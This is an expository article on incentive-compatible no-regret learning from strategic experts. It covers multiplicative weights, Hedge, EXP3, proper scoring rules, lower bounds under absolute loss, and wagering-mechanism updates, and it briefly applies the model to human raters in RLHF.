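# No-regret learning and incentive compatibility when expert advice is strategic

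## Learning from expert advice, and why experts might misreport

Prediction with expert advice is a standard problem in online learning, the part of machine learning that deals with data arriving one piece at a time. A learner has to forecast a long series of events with no knowledge of its own. Before each event it can consult a fixed group of experts, who may be people, polling firms or computer programs, and after each event it finds out how good their forecasts were. It does not know in advance which experts are better. The usual solution is to give every expert a weight, reduce the weights of those who forecast badly, and rely more on those with higher weights. Over time, methods of this kind do almost as well as the best expert in the group, whatever the events turn out to be.

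That guarantee takes the forecasts as given. But people and firms that gain money, reputation or influence over the final prediction from a high weight can choose their reports to raise it. Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible, or truthful, if reporting one's real belief is a best choice whatever the other participants report. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, formalized the question of whether a learning algorithm can be truthful and still predict nearly as well as its best expert.

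### The protocol

Later work mostly keeps the set-up of *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020). There are $K$ experts and $T$ rounds. Each round concerns an event with two possible results, coded 1 and 0, such as rain or no rain tomorrow. Round $t$ runs as follows.

1. Each expert $i$ holds a private belief $b_{i,t}$, the probability that the expert gives to the result 1.
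2. Each expert states a report $p_{i,t}$, also a number between 0 and 1, which may or may not equal the belief.
3. The learner makes its own prediction $\bar p_t$ from the reports.
4. The outcome $r_t$ becomes known, and a loss function $\ell$ assigns every forecast a penalty between 0 and 1.
5. The learner updates the experts' weights.

With squared error as the loss, $\ell(p,r)=(p-r)^2$, a report of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

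The algorithm stores a raw weight $w_{i,t}$ for each expert $i$. Dividing it by the total of all raw weights gives the weight share $\pi_{i,t}$. The learner can either select one expert at random, with probability equal to the expert's share, and repeat that expert's report, or predict the average of all the reports, weighted by the shares. Because squared error is convex, the average's loss is never higher than the expected loss of random selection. Most of the theory still uses random selection, which works for losses of any shape and lets experts interpret their shares as their chances of being selected.

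Regret measures the learner's success. It is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the single expert who did best over all $T$ rounds:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\bar p_t,r_t)-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(p_{i,t},r_t).$$

When the learner selects at random, the relevant quantity is expected regret. An algorithm has "no regret" if $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. This is a modest standard, because an algorithm with no regret may still perform poorly if every expert does.

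### Multiplicative weights and Hedge

The multiplicative weights update (MWU) starts every raw weight at 1 and after each round multiplies it by a factor that falls with the loss:

$$w_{i,t+1}=w_{i,t}\,(1-\eta\,\ell_{i,t}).$$

Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is the loss on expert $i$'s report, and the learning rate $\eta$, at most one half, determines how much a single bad forecast reduces an expert's weight. The following example has three experts and two rounds, with squared error and $\eta=0.5$. The event happens in round 1 but not in round 2.

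| Expert | Report 1 | Loss | Raw weight | Share | Report 2 | Loss | Raw weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.383 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.677 | 0.315 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.920 | 0.355 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.805 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.680 | 0.262 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.666 | 0.310 |

Expert A takes the lead with a bold forecast and loses it with the next one, which leaves the cautious B in front. A learner that selects an expert at random has an expected loss of 0.27 in round 1, when all shares are one third, and about 0.34 in round 2. B's total loss is 0.41, so the learner's regret after two rounds is roughly 0.20. A learner that averages the reports instead predicts 0.57 and then 0.54, and its regret is about 0.07. A's share after round 1 depends on the losses of B and C as well as A's own, since all three raw weights enter the total, and this matters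 for incentives.

The proof that regret stays small is short, and it shows exactly what the guarantee rests on. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, track the total raw weight. Let $L_t$ be the learner's expected loss in round $t$, that is, the average of the experts' losses weighted by their shares. Updating multiplies the total by exactly $1-\eta L_t$, which is at most $e^{-\eta L_t}$. After $T$ rounds the total is therefore no larger than $K e^{-\eta\sum_t L_t}$. It is also no smaller than the raw weight of any one expert, $\prod_t(1-\eta\,\ell_{i,t})$. Comparing the two, taking logarithms and using $\ln(1-x)\ge -x-x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and one half gives, for every expert $i$,

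$$\sum_t L_t\;\le\;\sum_t \ell_{i,t}+\eta T+\frac{\ln K}{\eta}.$$

A small $\eta$ increases the last term because the learner is slow to drop bad experts, while a large $\eta$ increases the term before it because the learner overreacts. Setting $\eta=\sqrt{\ln K/T}$ balances the two terms and gives regret of at most $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$, provided $T$ is large enough to keep $\eta$ below one half. With ten experts, the bound is about 96 over 1,000 rounds, or 0.096 per round, and falls below 0.01 per round over 100,000 rounds. The bound depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as experts are added.

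Hedge, which Freund and Schapire (1997) introduced in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, uses an exponential factor in place of the linear one:

$$w_{i,t+1}=w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{i,t}}.$$

For small $\eta$ the two factors are nearly equal, and Hedge has the same $O(\sqrt{T\ln K})$ regret. Freund and Schapire also point to a lower bound showing that, for general losses, no algorithm can improve on the square-root term by more than a constant factor. For squared error, however, a suitably tuned Hedge that averages the reports has only $O(\ln K)$ regret, which does not grow with the number of rounds. Freeman and colleagues recount this result from earlier work by Kivinen and Warmuth. A truthful algorithm with $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ regret therefore matches the best possible rate for general losses but falls well short of the best rate for squared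 error.

### When the learner sees one report

In the full-information setting, the learner sees every expert's report, so it can score all of them once the outcome is known. Under bandit feedback, it selects one expert and sees only that expert's report, so it cannot score the others. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and sees only the payoff of the machine played. Bandit feedback is the natural model when each report takes money or work to obtain. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, point out that only the selected expert then needs to form a belief, which helps if forming one takes research.

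The standard algorithm is EXP3, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. It runs Hedge on estimates in place of the losses it cannot see. Written for losses (the original uses rewards), the estimate for the selected expert is the observed loss divided by the probability of selecting that expert, and the estimate for everyone else is zero:

$$\hat\ell_{i,t}=\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{\tilde\pi_{i,t}}\ \text{ if the learner selected } i,\quad \text{otherwise } 0;\qquad w_{i,t+1}=w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\hat\ell_{i,t}}.$$

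Suppose the learner selects an expert with probability 0.1 and the expert's loss is 0.3. The estimate is 0.3/0.1 = 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.3, the true loss. But single estimates vary widely, and they vary more as the selection probability falls. Auer and colleagues therefore mix in a little uniform exploration, $\tilde\pi_{i,t}=(1-\gamma)\pi_{i,t}+\gamma/K$, where $\gamma$ is small. Every expert then has at least a $\gamma/K$ chance of selection, so the learner still sometimes selects an expert who starts badly and improves later.

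The regret of EXP3 is $O(\sqrt{TK\ln K})$, with a constant of 2.63 in the original analysis. This is larger than Hedge's bound by a factor of order $\sqrt{K}$. With ten experts and 100,000 rounds, EXP3 guarantees regret of at most about 0.04 per round, roughly four times the full-information figure. Little of that gap is avoidable, since Auer and colleagues prove that every bandit algorithm has regret of order at least $\sqrt{KT}$ on some instance. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) therefore treats the EXP3 rate as essentially optimal. All of these rates are for settings with no truthfulness requirement.

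### Regret against beliefs

The proof of the MWU regret bound requires only that losses lie between 0 and 1. Arora and colleagues stress that the events may be correlated in any way and may even depend on the current weights. The bound therefore holds whether reports are honest, careless or deliberately false. But it does not fully protect the learner against strategic experts, because it compares the learner with the best expert *as reported*. If the reports are worse than the experts' beliefs, the learner is held to a lower standard. Roughgarden and Schrijvers distinguish an expert's reported loss from the true loss, which the expert's belief would have incurred, and call guarantees on reported losses "not immediately meaningful".

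In an artificial example, a learner can have zero regret against experts' reports while its regret against their beliefs grows linearly. Suppose two experts both report 0.5 in every round. Under squared error, each report loses 0.25 per round and so does the learner, so its regret against the reports is exactly zero. If one of the experts knew every outcome in advance, predictions based on that expert's beliefs would have had zero loss, and the learner's regret against them is $T/4$ after $T$ rounds. The algorithm cannot detect this gap because it receives only the reports.

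Belief regret is the measure that registers this failure. It replaces the reports in the benchmark with beliefs:

$$R_T^{\text{belief}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\bar p_t,r_t)-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(b_{i,t},r_t).$$

Komiyama and colleagues, who define belief regret in this form, remark that no mechanism can guarantee that it stays low if experts misreport wildly. Freeman and colleagues call the same quantity strategic regret and note that it can be higher or lower than ordinary regret, since a false report sometimes happens to be more accurate than the expert's actual belief. If the algorithm is truthful and experts respond to its incentives, their reports equal their beliefs, so the two measures are equal and any classical regret bound for the algorithm also bounds belief regret.

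Exact truthfulness is enough for this, though small lies do limited harm. Under squared error, moving a report by $\delta$ changes its loss by at most $2\delta$, so if every report is within $\delta$ of the belief, belief regret exceeds ordinary regret by at most $2\delta T$. For this bound on belief regret to grow more slowly than $T$, $\delta$ has to shrink as $T$ increases.

Accuracy is one reason to want truthful reports, and saving experts effort is another. An expert facing a manipulable algorithm has to study its update rule and guess what the others will report. Freeman and colleagues consider this a burden on experts, and Komiyama and colleagues add that under a truthful mechanism, experts can spend that effort on forming better beliefs.

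### Proper losses, and what they leave open

The choice of loss function is the first place where honesty can fail. A loss is proper if an expert who wants to minimise expected loss can do no better than to report the belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Squared error is strictly proper. For an expert with belief $b$ who reports $p$, the expected loss is

$$\begin{aligned}
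\mathbb{E}\,(p-r)^2&=b\,(1-p)^2+(1-b)\,p^2\\
&=p^2-2bp+b\\
&=(p-b)^2+b(1-b).
\end{aligned}$$

The expert can't affect the second term. The first term is zero when $p=b$ and positive otherwise, so moving the report away from $b$ by $\delta$ raises the expected loss by exactly $\delta^2$. Absolute error, $|p-r|$, is not proper. Its expected value, $b+p(1-2b)$, is linear in $p$, so an extreme report is always optimal. For example, an expert who believes 0.49 should report 0.

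A proper loss function guarantees that honesty is the best strategy only for an expert who wants to minimise expected loss, and experts seldom have exactly that aim. For example, eleven forecasters might compete to predict a single event that they all believe has probability 0.6. The forecaster with the lowest squared error wins a prize, and the organisers break ties at random. If everyone is honest, each has a one in eleven chance of winning. A forecaster who reports 0.61 while the others stay honest wins outright if the event happens, which the forecaster believes has a 60 per cent chance. This raises the forecaster's expected loss by only 0.0001. Honesty is a bad strategy here even though the loss function is proper, because the prize depends on how forecasters compare with each other. An expert's share of the weight also depends on how the expert compares with others, and Freeman and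 colleagues show that under MWU with squared error, an expert who believes the probability is 0.5 can sometimes raise their expected share by reporting a higher probability.

### Pollsters and forecasting tournaments

A recurring example in this literature is the rating of pollsters. As Roughgarden and Schrijvers described it in 2017, FiveThirtyEight weighted polling firms by past performance, among other factors, and fed the weighted average into its election simulations. It also published the ratings, and a firm could lose business over a low one. The ratings relied mainly on absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, suggest that a pollster may therefore take risks and report more extreme beliefs to climb the leaderboard.

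Forecasting tournaments have steeper rewards. The Good Judgment Project, which competed in a geopolitical forecasting contest run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, named its top 2 per cent "superforecasters" and gave them perks such as paid conference travel. Some of them later got jobs with its spin-off company. The data-science platform Kaggle runs a yearly contest to predict college basketball results, and in 2023 the top eight places won money. Cut-offs like these give forecasters just below them good reason to gamble with their forecasts.

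These cases establish a motive for misreporting but do not measure how much of it takes place, and Freeman and colleagues say only that it is natural to expect some. The documented example that authors cite most often is the "wet bias" of consumer weather forecasts, where a 5 per cent chance of rain may be reported as 25 per cent. But Roughgarden and Schrijvers attribute this bias to people's dislike of being surprised by rain. Improving how an algorithm weights its forecasters would not remove their wish to please an audience.

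### Raters in the place of experts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to fit a language model to people's preferences, can run as a similar loop. Human raters compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people prefer. They then adjust the language model to score well on those predictions without drifting far from its starting point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that production teams rarely go through these steps only once, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies them as a repeated cycle. In online RLHF, which Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, the learner asks for new comparisons during training. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning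 from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, treat this loop as an expert problem. The raters are the experts, and each reports a probability that one answer is better than the other. The system trains the model on a weighted average of these reports. After customers' use shows which answer was better, it reweights the raters by how close their reports came to that outcome. By Hao and Duan's account, current practice weights all raters equally, so the reweighting is their own addition, and it gives raters a motive to report whatever earns them more weight. Their later paper, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), applies the scheme to uses such as navigation, where road sensors eventually reveal whether a route was congested. Most questions that raters answer have no such later check, which is one reason to doubt that raters can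 be treated as experts in this sense.

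## Truthful reporting when experts want a larger raw weight

An expert's best report depends on what the expert wants from the learner. Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that each expert wants the largest possible raw weight after the next update and ignores later rounds and other experts' weights. This is the easiest case to analyse, because truthfulness depends only on the weight-update formula. With squared loss, experts report honestly if the learner uses ordinary multiplicative weights. For absolute loss, Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that no algorithm in a broad class has vanishing regret against the experts' beliefs.

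### When a multiplicative update is truthful

In this model the learner multiplies each raw weight by a positive factor $f$, which depends only on that expert's own report and on the outcome:

$$w_{i,t+1}=f(p_{i,t},r_t)\,w_{i,t}.$$

An expert with belief $b$ who reports $p$ expects the next weight to be

$$\mathbb{E}[w_{i,t+1}]=w_{i,t}\,\bigl[\,b\,f(p,1)+(1-b)\,f(p,0)\,\bigr].$$

The current weight is a positive constant that the expert can no longer change, so the expert's best report is the one that maximizes the bracket, which does not depend on the other experts' reports. Honesty is therefore always a best choice exactly when the bracket is largest at $p=b$ for every belief $b$. That condition defines a proper scoring rule, which is a proper loss with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Roughgarden and Schrijvers's first result is that an update is truthful if and only if its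 factor is a proper scoring rule. If the rule is strictly proper, honesty is the only best choice.

The equivalence lets designers use decades of earlier work on proper scoring rules. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Brier introduced the quadratic score in 1950 to stop forecasters from gaming their evaluations, and that McCarthy stated the general concept in 1956. The rule must be bounded here because weights have to stay positive. This excludes the logarithmic score, which has an unlimited penalty for giving probability zero to something that then happens. Any bounded proper rule will work after the learner rescales it and adds a constant, because neither step changes which report is best.

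With squared error, the standard multiplicative factor is $1-\eta(p-r)^2$. Squared error is strictly proper, so at any learning rate the factor's expected value is largest when the expert reports its belief, $p=b$. Multiplicative weights with squared error is therefore strictly truthful in this model without modification, and its usual regret bound of $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$ also bounds belief regret. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024) note in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* that the same holds for any proper loss.

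Hedge is not truthful even when experts want a larger raw weight. With a linear update factor, the expected weight is linear in the expected loss, but Hedge's exponential factor is convex in the loss, so an expert gains from making the loss more variable. With squared error and a learning rate of $\eta=0.5$, an expert who believes 0.8 does best by reporting about 0.85. The distortion shrinks as the learning rate falls, and at $\eta=0.01$ the best report is about 0.801.

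Experts gain nothing by colluding if the update is proper. Each expert's expected weight depends only on that expert's own report, so a group maximises its total expected weight when every member is honest. Roughgarden and Schrijvers remark that this is unusual, since standard results for auctions no longer hold when bidders collude. A reviewer of their conference paper warned that this result might not hold if the weights had to sum to one.

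### Why absolute loss pushes reports to 0 or 1

Suppose instead that the learner updates with absolute loss, so that the factor is $1-\eta|p-r|$. Expected absolute loss is linear in the report, as the previous section showed, so the expected weight is highest at 0 or 1. Roughgarden and Schrijvers give an example with two experts whose beliefs are 0.49 and 1. The first expert does best by reporting 0, which gives an expected weight of $1-0.49\eta$, compared with $1-0.4998\eta$ for an honest report. The second expert honestly reports 1. The average belief is 0.745, which favours the outcome 1, but the learner sees one report of 0 and one of 1 from equally weighted experts and has to break a tie. The first expert's lie gains less than $0.01\eta$ in expected weight but deprives the learner of most of the information in that expert's belief.

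The reason is that absolute error elicits a median and squared error a mean, as *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) explains. Raising a report by a small amount reduces the absolute error by that amount if the outcome lies above the report and increases it by the same amount if the outcome lies below. A forecaster therefore does best by reporting the point that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, which is the median. When the outcome is either 0 or 1, the median is 0 for any belief below one half and 1 for any belief above it. At exactly one half, every report is equally good. The mean is the belief itself.

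An expert who responds to absolute loss in this way tells the learner only which outcome they think is more likely. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that absolute loss then becomes zero-one loss, which is 0 if that outcome happens and 1 otherwise.

### How far the learner can fall behind

Roughgarden and Schrijvers study two kinds of learner. A deterministic learner predicts 1 if the weighted average of the reports is at least one half, and 0 otherwise, so its absolute loss is simply its number of mistakes. A randomised learner predicts 1 with a probability that normally equals the weighted average. In both cases they compare the learner's total loss $M$ with $m$, the loss that the best expert's beliefs would have incurred, and look for the smallest ratio $\alpha$ that guarantees

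$$M\le\alpha\,m+o(T),$$

where $o(T)$ stands for terms that grow more slowly than $T$. Only $\alpha=1$ amounts to no regret. With honest experts, the standard absolute-loss update achieves $\alpha=2$ for a deterministic learner and $\alpha=1$ for a randomised one.

With strategic experts, the deterministic learner's ratio rises to 4. In the worst case, one expert reports 0 in every round, another reports 1, and the outcome is always the opposite of the learner's prediction, so the learner makes $T$ mistakes in $T$ rounds. Exactly one expert is wrong in each round, so the better expert is wrong at most $T/2$ times. But the experts' beliefs can be much more accurate than their reports. Suppose each expert is certain when they are right and only just leans the wrong way when they are wrong. Each wrong report then comes from a belief with a loss of about one half, so the better expert's true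 loss is at most about $T/4$, a quarter of the learner's.

Rounding at most doubles an expert's loss. A rounded report has a loss of 1 only if the belief was on the wrong side of one half, and reporting that belief honestly would already have lost at least one half. The ratios of 2 and 1 under honest reporting therefore rise to at most 4 and 2. The randomised learner can also reach its limit of 2, because it loses at least one half per round if the outcome always goes against the expert with more weight.

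To get honest reports, the learner has to update with a strictly proper rule while still measuring its own errors by absolute loss. Roughgarden and Schrijvers's best deterministic algorithm uses the spherical rule. This scales the pair $(p,1-p)$ to length one and pays the expert the entry for the outcome that occurred. Writing $s=|p-r|$ for the absolute loss, the factor is

$$f=1-\eta\left(1-\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}}\right).$$

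The expected payment is the inner product of $(b,1-b)$ with a unit vector, so it is largest when the two vectors point in the same direction, which happens when $p=b$.

The guarantee follows from tracking the total weight, as in the proof for multiplicative weights. When the learner makes a mistake, the weighted average of $s$ is at least one half. The square root is never below $1/\sqrt2$, so the total weight falls by a fraction of at least $(1-\sqrt2/2)\,\eta$, or about $0.293\eta$. Under the standard update it would fall by at least $0.5\eta$. The best expert's weight stays above $(1-\eta)^m$. Comparing the two weights gives a ratio of $1/(1-\sqrt2/2) = 2+\sqrt2 \approx 3.41$. The same argument gives a weaker ratio of 4 for updates that use squared error.

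For the randomised learner they use the Brier rule, which here simplifies to $f=1-\eta s^2$, the ordinary squared-error update. Its weakness is small errors. If every expert is off by 0.1, the learner loses 0.1 but the total weight falls by only $0.01\eta$. The algorithm therefore rounds its prediction to 0 or 1 whenever the weighted average is within 0.382 of either. There are two ways for it to incur a loss:

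- If it rounds the wrong way, it loses 1. The weighted average of $s$ is then at least 0.618, so the average of $s^2$ is at least $0.618^2=0.382$.
- If it does not round, its loss $L$ is at least 0.382. The average of $s^2$ is at least $L^2$, and so at least $0.382L$.

Either way, the total weight falls by at least $0.382\eta$ per unit of loss, and $1/0.382$ is 2.62.

| Learner | Honest experts, standard update | Strategic experts, standard update | Strategic experts, strictly truthful update |
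|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2 | 4 | at most 3.41 (spherical) |
| Randomised | 1 | 2 | at most 2.62 (Brier, with rounding) |

Truthfulness thus improves the worst-case guarantee for deterministic learners but not, so far, for randomised ones. Roughgarden and Schrijvers do not make this comparison. The 2.62 is only an upper bound, so the truthful algorithm may do better. A randomised learner can also achieve the ratio of 2 with honest reports if it does the rounding itself. It collects a probability from each expert, rounds it to 0 or 1, and uses the rounded number for both scoring and prediction. This is an instance of what Brehmer and Gneiting call properization, which makes a score proper by applying it to the forecaster's best response. Honest reporting is then optimal but not uniquely so, because an expert who believes 0.49 does equally well by reporting 0.01.

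### The lower bound

No strictly proper update brings the deterministic ratio down to 2. The proof starts with an expert whose belief is one half. Suppose the rule treats the two outcomes symmetrically, and scale it so that a report of 0 or 1 scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Either report then has an expected score of one half for this expert. A strictly proper rule must give the honest report a higher expected score, so a report of one half must score $\tfrac12+\gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$. Roughgarden and Schrijvers call $\gamma$ the scoring rule gap. It is 0.25 for squared error and about 0.207 for the spherical rule.

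Because of this gap, experts with the same absolute loss can end up with different weights. An expert who always reports one half and an expert who always reports 0 or 1 but is right half the time both lose one half per round on average, yet the first keeps more weight. An adversary who chooses the beliefs and outcomes can exploit this. With squared error, three honest experts and a deterministic learner, 900 rounds could go as follows.

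1. For 800 rounds, A reports 0.5, B reports 0 and C reports 1, and the outcome is always the opposite of the learner's prediction. B and C take turns at being wrong. The learner loses 800 and each expert loses 400.
2. For the last 100 rounds, A reports 1, B reports 0 and C reports 0.5, and the outcome is always 0. The learner follows A, who still has more weight than B, and loses another 100. B loses nothing.

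The learner has lost 900 and B 400, a ratio of 2.25. For other symmetric rules, the proof gives $2+1/\lceil 1/\gamma\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up, which is 2.2 for the spherical rule. A longer second phase strengthens the bound. When $\eta$ is small, the first phase multiplies A's weight by about $e^{-200\eta}$ and B's by about $e^{-400\eta}$, so A stays ahead for nearly 200 further rounds. The ratio then approaches 1,000/400, or 2.5. For asymmetric rules, Roughgarden and Schrijvers use a different construction, in which two opposed experts are wrong equally often but end up with different weights.

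The result for randomised learners follows from the deterministic case. Whenever the deterministic learner makes a mistake, at least half the weight is on the wrong outcome, so a randomised learner with the same weights has an expected loss of at least one half. Over the 900 rounds above, its expected loss is at least 450 and B's loss is 400, so its regret is at least 50 and grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

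Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that the deterministic ratio also stays above 2 for some untruthful updates. Their result depends on the rationality function, which maps each belief to the expert's best report, and it holds if this function is continuous or not strictly increasing. It needs a separate proof because the usual revelation principle argument may fail here. In that argument, a truthful mechanism collects everyone's beliefs, works out the reports they would have made to an untruthful mechanism, and achieves the same result. Here, reports determine both the weights and the learner's predictions, so the simulated algorithm may predict differently from the original. If the rationality function is not strictly increasing, two different beliefs lead to the same report or to reports in the wrong order, and the adversary can assign whichever belief makes the expert look better, much as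 in the example with a ratio of 4. If the function is continuous, the factor becomes a proper scoring rule once it is written in terms of beliefs, and the gap reappears.

According to the paper's abstract, no algorithm has vanishing regret under absolute loss. But the theorems cover only algorithms whose factor depends on just the expert's own report and the outcome, and whose predictions depend on just the weighted totals of the reports. Each belief must also lead to a single best report. The theorems apply to the standard update and Hedge, but not to an update for which the best report rises with the belief and jumps at some point, or to one that makes an expert's weight depend on the other experts' reports.

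### Simulations

Roughgarden and Schrijvers simulated ten experts over 10,000 rounds to see whether the worst cases are typical. They used a randomised learner with $\eta=0.01$ and averaged the results over 30 runs. A fair coin decided each outcome. Each expert was in either a good or a bad state and switched with probability 0.1 in each round. In the good state, the distance between belief and outcome was an exponential variable with mean 0.2, capped at 1. In the bad state, it was uniform between 0.5 and 1. The experts reported honestly under three strictly proper updates (Brier, spherical and one from the Beta family) and rounded their beliefs to 0 or 1 under the standard absolute-loss update.

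Under the standard update, the learner's loss levelled off at between 1.15 and 1.2 times the best expert's. Under the truthful updates, the ratio dropped below 1.05 by round 2,000 and was about 1.02 at the end. After 200,000 rounds, it was 1.14 under the standard update and about 1.003 under the truthful updates. The choice of truthful rule made little difference.

Rounding causes almost all of the long-run gap. All ten experts follow the same random process, so over many rounds they are about equally good, and even a learner that never changed its weights would come close to the best of them. Under the stated distributions, the average belief loses 0.474 per round and the average rounded report loses 0.541, a ratio of 1.14, which matches the simulated figure. The simulation shows that rounding can destroy useful information outside the worst case, but it is a weak test of whether truthful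 updates find good experts, because no expert was better than the others for long.

A second set of simulations used adversarial sequences based on the lower-bound proof, with $\eta=0.0001$. The deterministic ratios were 2.25 for the Brier rule, 2.21 for the spherical rule, and 2.44 for a Beta rule with a gap of 0.44. A larger gap did more harm in these sequences, which supports preferring the spherical rule.

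### Why later algorithms can have vanishing regret

These negative results all concern a learner whose own loss is absolute. In the same model with squared error, the standard algorithm is truthful and has vanishing belief regret. The positive results that followed also rely on proper losses, so they do not contradict the lower bound. Freeman and colleagues prove a regret bound of $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for every bounded proper loss, and Komiyama and colleagues assume a strictly proper one. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) obtains $O(\sqrt T)$ regret against the experts' beliefs using the quadratic score.

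The lower bound's practical importance depends on who needs absolute loss. One reviewer of Roughgarden and Schrijvers's paper argued that forecasters should always be judged by an incentive-compatible measure, and that the FiveThirtyEight example does not fit the model. Polls are not probability forecasts, and FiveThirtyEight compared them with vote shares, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A pollster whose median estimate of a candidate's share is 52 per cent minimises expected absolute error by reporting 52, and so has no incentive to shift the report towards 0 or 1.

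Absolute loss is more natural for a learner that has to commit to one outcome, because it then equals the probability of choosing wrongly. But it is an odd way to measure the experts. An expert with a belief of 0.49 gets a loss of either 0.49 or 0.51, as if they would decide by tossing a weighted coin. The benchmark could instead be the number of mistakes each expert would make by always choosing the outcome they think more likely. This is zero-one loss, which is proper. The standard randomised algorithm has no regret against this benchmark, because the experts' rounded reports are exactly those choices.

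The assumption that experts want a larger raw weight is easier to challenge. Freeman and colleagues object that doubling every raw weight gives no expert more influence, so they study experts who want a larger share of the total weight. Roughgarden and Schrijvers had themselves listed this case as an open problem.

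## Truthful reporting when experts want a larger share of the weight

Freeman and colleagues argue that reputation is relative, so they model experts as choosing each report to maximise their expected share of the total weight in the next round, while still ignoring later rounds. Multiplicative weights with squared error is truthful when experts want more raw weight, but not when they want a larger share. Freeman and colleagues replace it with the Weighted-Score Update (WSU), which takes its formula from a truthful betting scheme and keeps the regret bound of $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$.

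### How normalising the weights rewards a lie

An example from Freeman and colleagues shows the problem, here with three experts and $\eta=0.5$. All raw weights start at 1. One expert believes 0.5 and the other two report 0. If the event happens, each rival's raw weight falls to 0.5, and otherwise it stays at 1. The first expert's expected share after reporting $p$ is therefore

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{1-\frac12(1-p)^2}{2-\frac12(1-p)^2}+\frac12\cdot\frac{1-\frac12p^2}{3-\frac12p^2}.$$

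An honest report of 0.5 gives the expert a 0.4667 share of the weight if the event happens and 0.3043 if it does not, or 0.3855 on average. Reporting about 0.533 gives the highest average share, 0.3857, so honesty is no longer the best choice, though the gain from misreporting is tiny.

The lie raises the expert's expected share because an extra unit of raw weight adds more to the share if the event happens than if it does not. If an expert has raw weight $w$ and the others have $O$ in total, the share is $w/(w+O)$, and it grows at the rate $O/(w+O)^2$ as $w$ increases. At the honest report, this rate is 0.284 if the event happens and 0.242 if it does not. The same gain in raw weight therefore adds about 18 per cent more share if the event happens, so the expert shades the report towards the event. An expert with less than half the total weight generally gains the most share from extra weight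 when the rivals do badly. With only one rival, the expert would hold more than half the weight after the event, and the best report drops to 0.486.

The size of the lie depends on the learning rate and on how many rivals agree. With three experts and $\eta=0.1$, the best report is only 0.508. With 99 rivals who all report 0 and $\eta=0.5$, the best report is 0.66, which raises the expert's expected share by about 1.5 per cent.

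Gradient descent, another standard way to update the shares, has a worse version of the problem. It adjusts the shares to reduce the squared error of the average report, so it rewards experts for pulling that average towards the outcome. Freeman and colleagues consider an expert with a share of 0.1 and a belief of 0.6 whose nine rivals all report 0. They show that the expert does better by reporting 0.61 than 0.6 at almost any learning rate. Lowering the rate does not fix this, because at low rates the best report is 1.

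### Wagering mechanisms

A wagering mechanism is a one-round betting scheme. Each player $i$ states a probability $p_i$ and stakes an amount $m_i$. After the outcome, the mechanism divides the pot among the players, and nobody can lose more than their stake. The mechanism is budget-balanced if the payouts add up to the stakes, so that the organiser neither pays nor profits. In *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008) looked for budget-balanced wagering mechanisms that are also truthful.

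Ordinary racecourse betting does not qualify. In a parimutuel market, players bet on an outcome and the winners split the pot in proportion to their stakes. The best bet depends on what everyone else has done, as Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms*, explain. A player who gives the event a 60 per cent chance and stakes a small sum should bet against it if more than 60 per cent of the money is already on it. The difficulty comes from dividing by the winners' total stake, which makes payoffs nonlinear. Multiplying every player's net payoff by the winners' fraction of the pot removes that denominator. A proper score $s$ between 0 and 1 can then take the place of the win-or-lose result, and player $i$ receives

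$$\Pi_i=m_i\left(1+s(p_i,r)-\frac{\sum_j m_j\,s(p_j,r)}{M}\right),\qquad M=\sum_j m_j.$$

This is the weighted-score payment of the 2008 paper. A player profits when their score beats the stake-weighted average. When the payouts are added up, the scores cancel and leave $M$, so the scheme is budget-balanced. It is also truthful. Player $i$'s score appears once directly and once inside the average, and together these terms contribute $m_i(1-m_i/M)\,s(p_i,r)$. The factor multiplying the score is positive as long as somebody else has staked something, so the player does best by maximising their expected score, and a proper score makes honesty optimal. The other players' scores only add an amount that player $i$ cannot influence, so it does not matter if the player thinks the others' reports are correlated with the outcome.

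The 2008 paper also proves that, among mechanisms with smooth payouts, only weighted-score payments are budget-balanced, truthful, anonymous, sybilproof and normal. Sybilproof means that players who make the same report gain nothing by splitting or merging their accounts. Normal means that a player who improves their own expected payout by changing a report never improves anyone else's.

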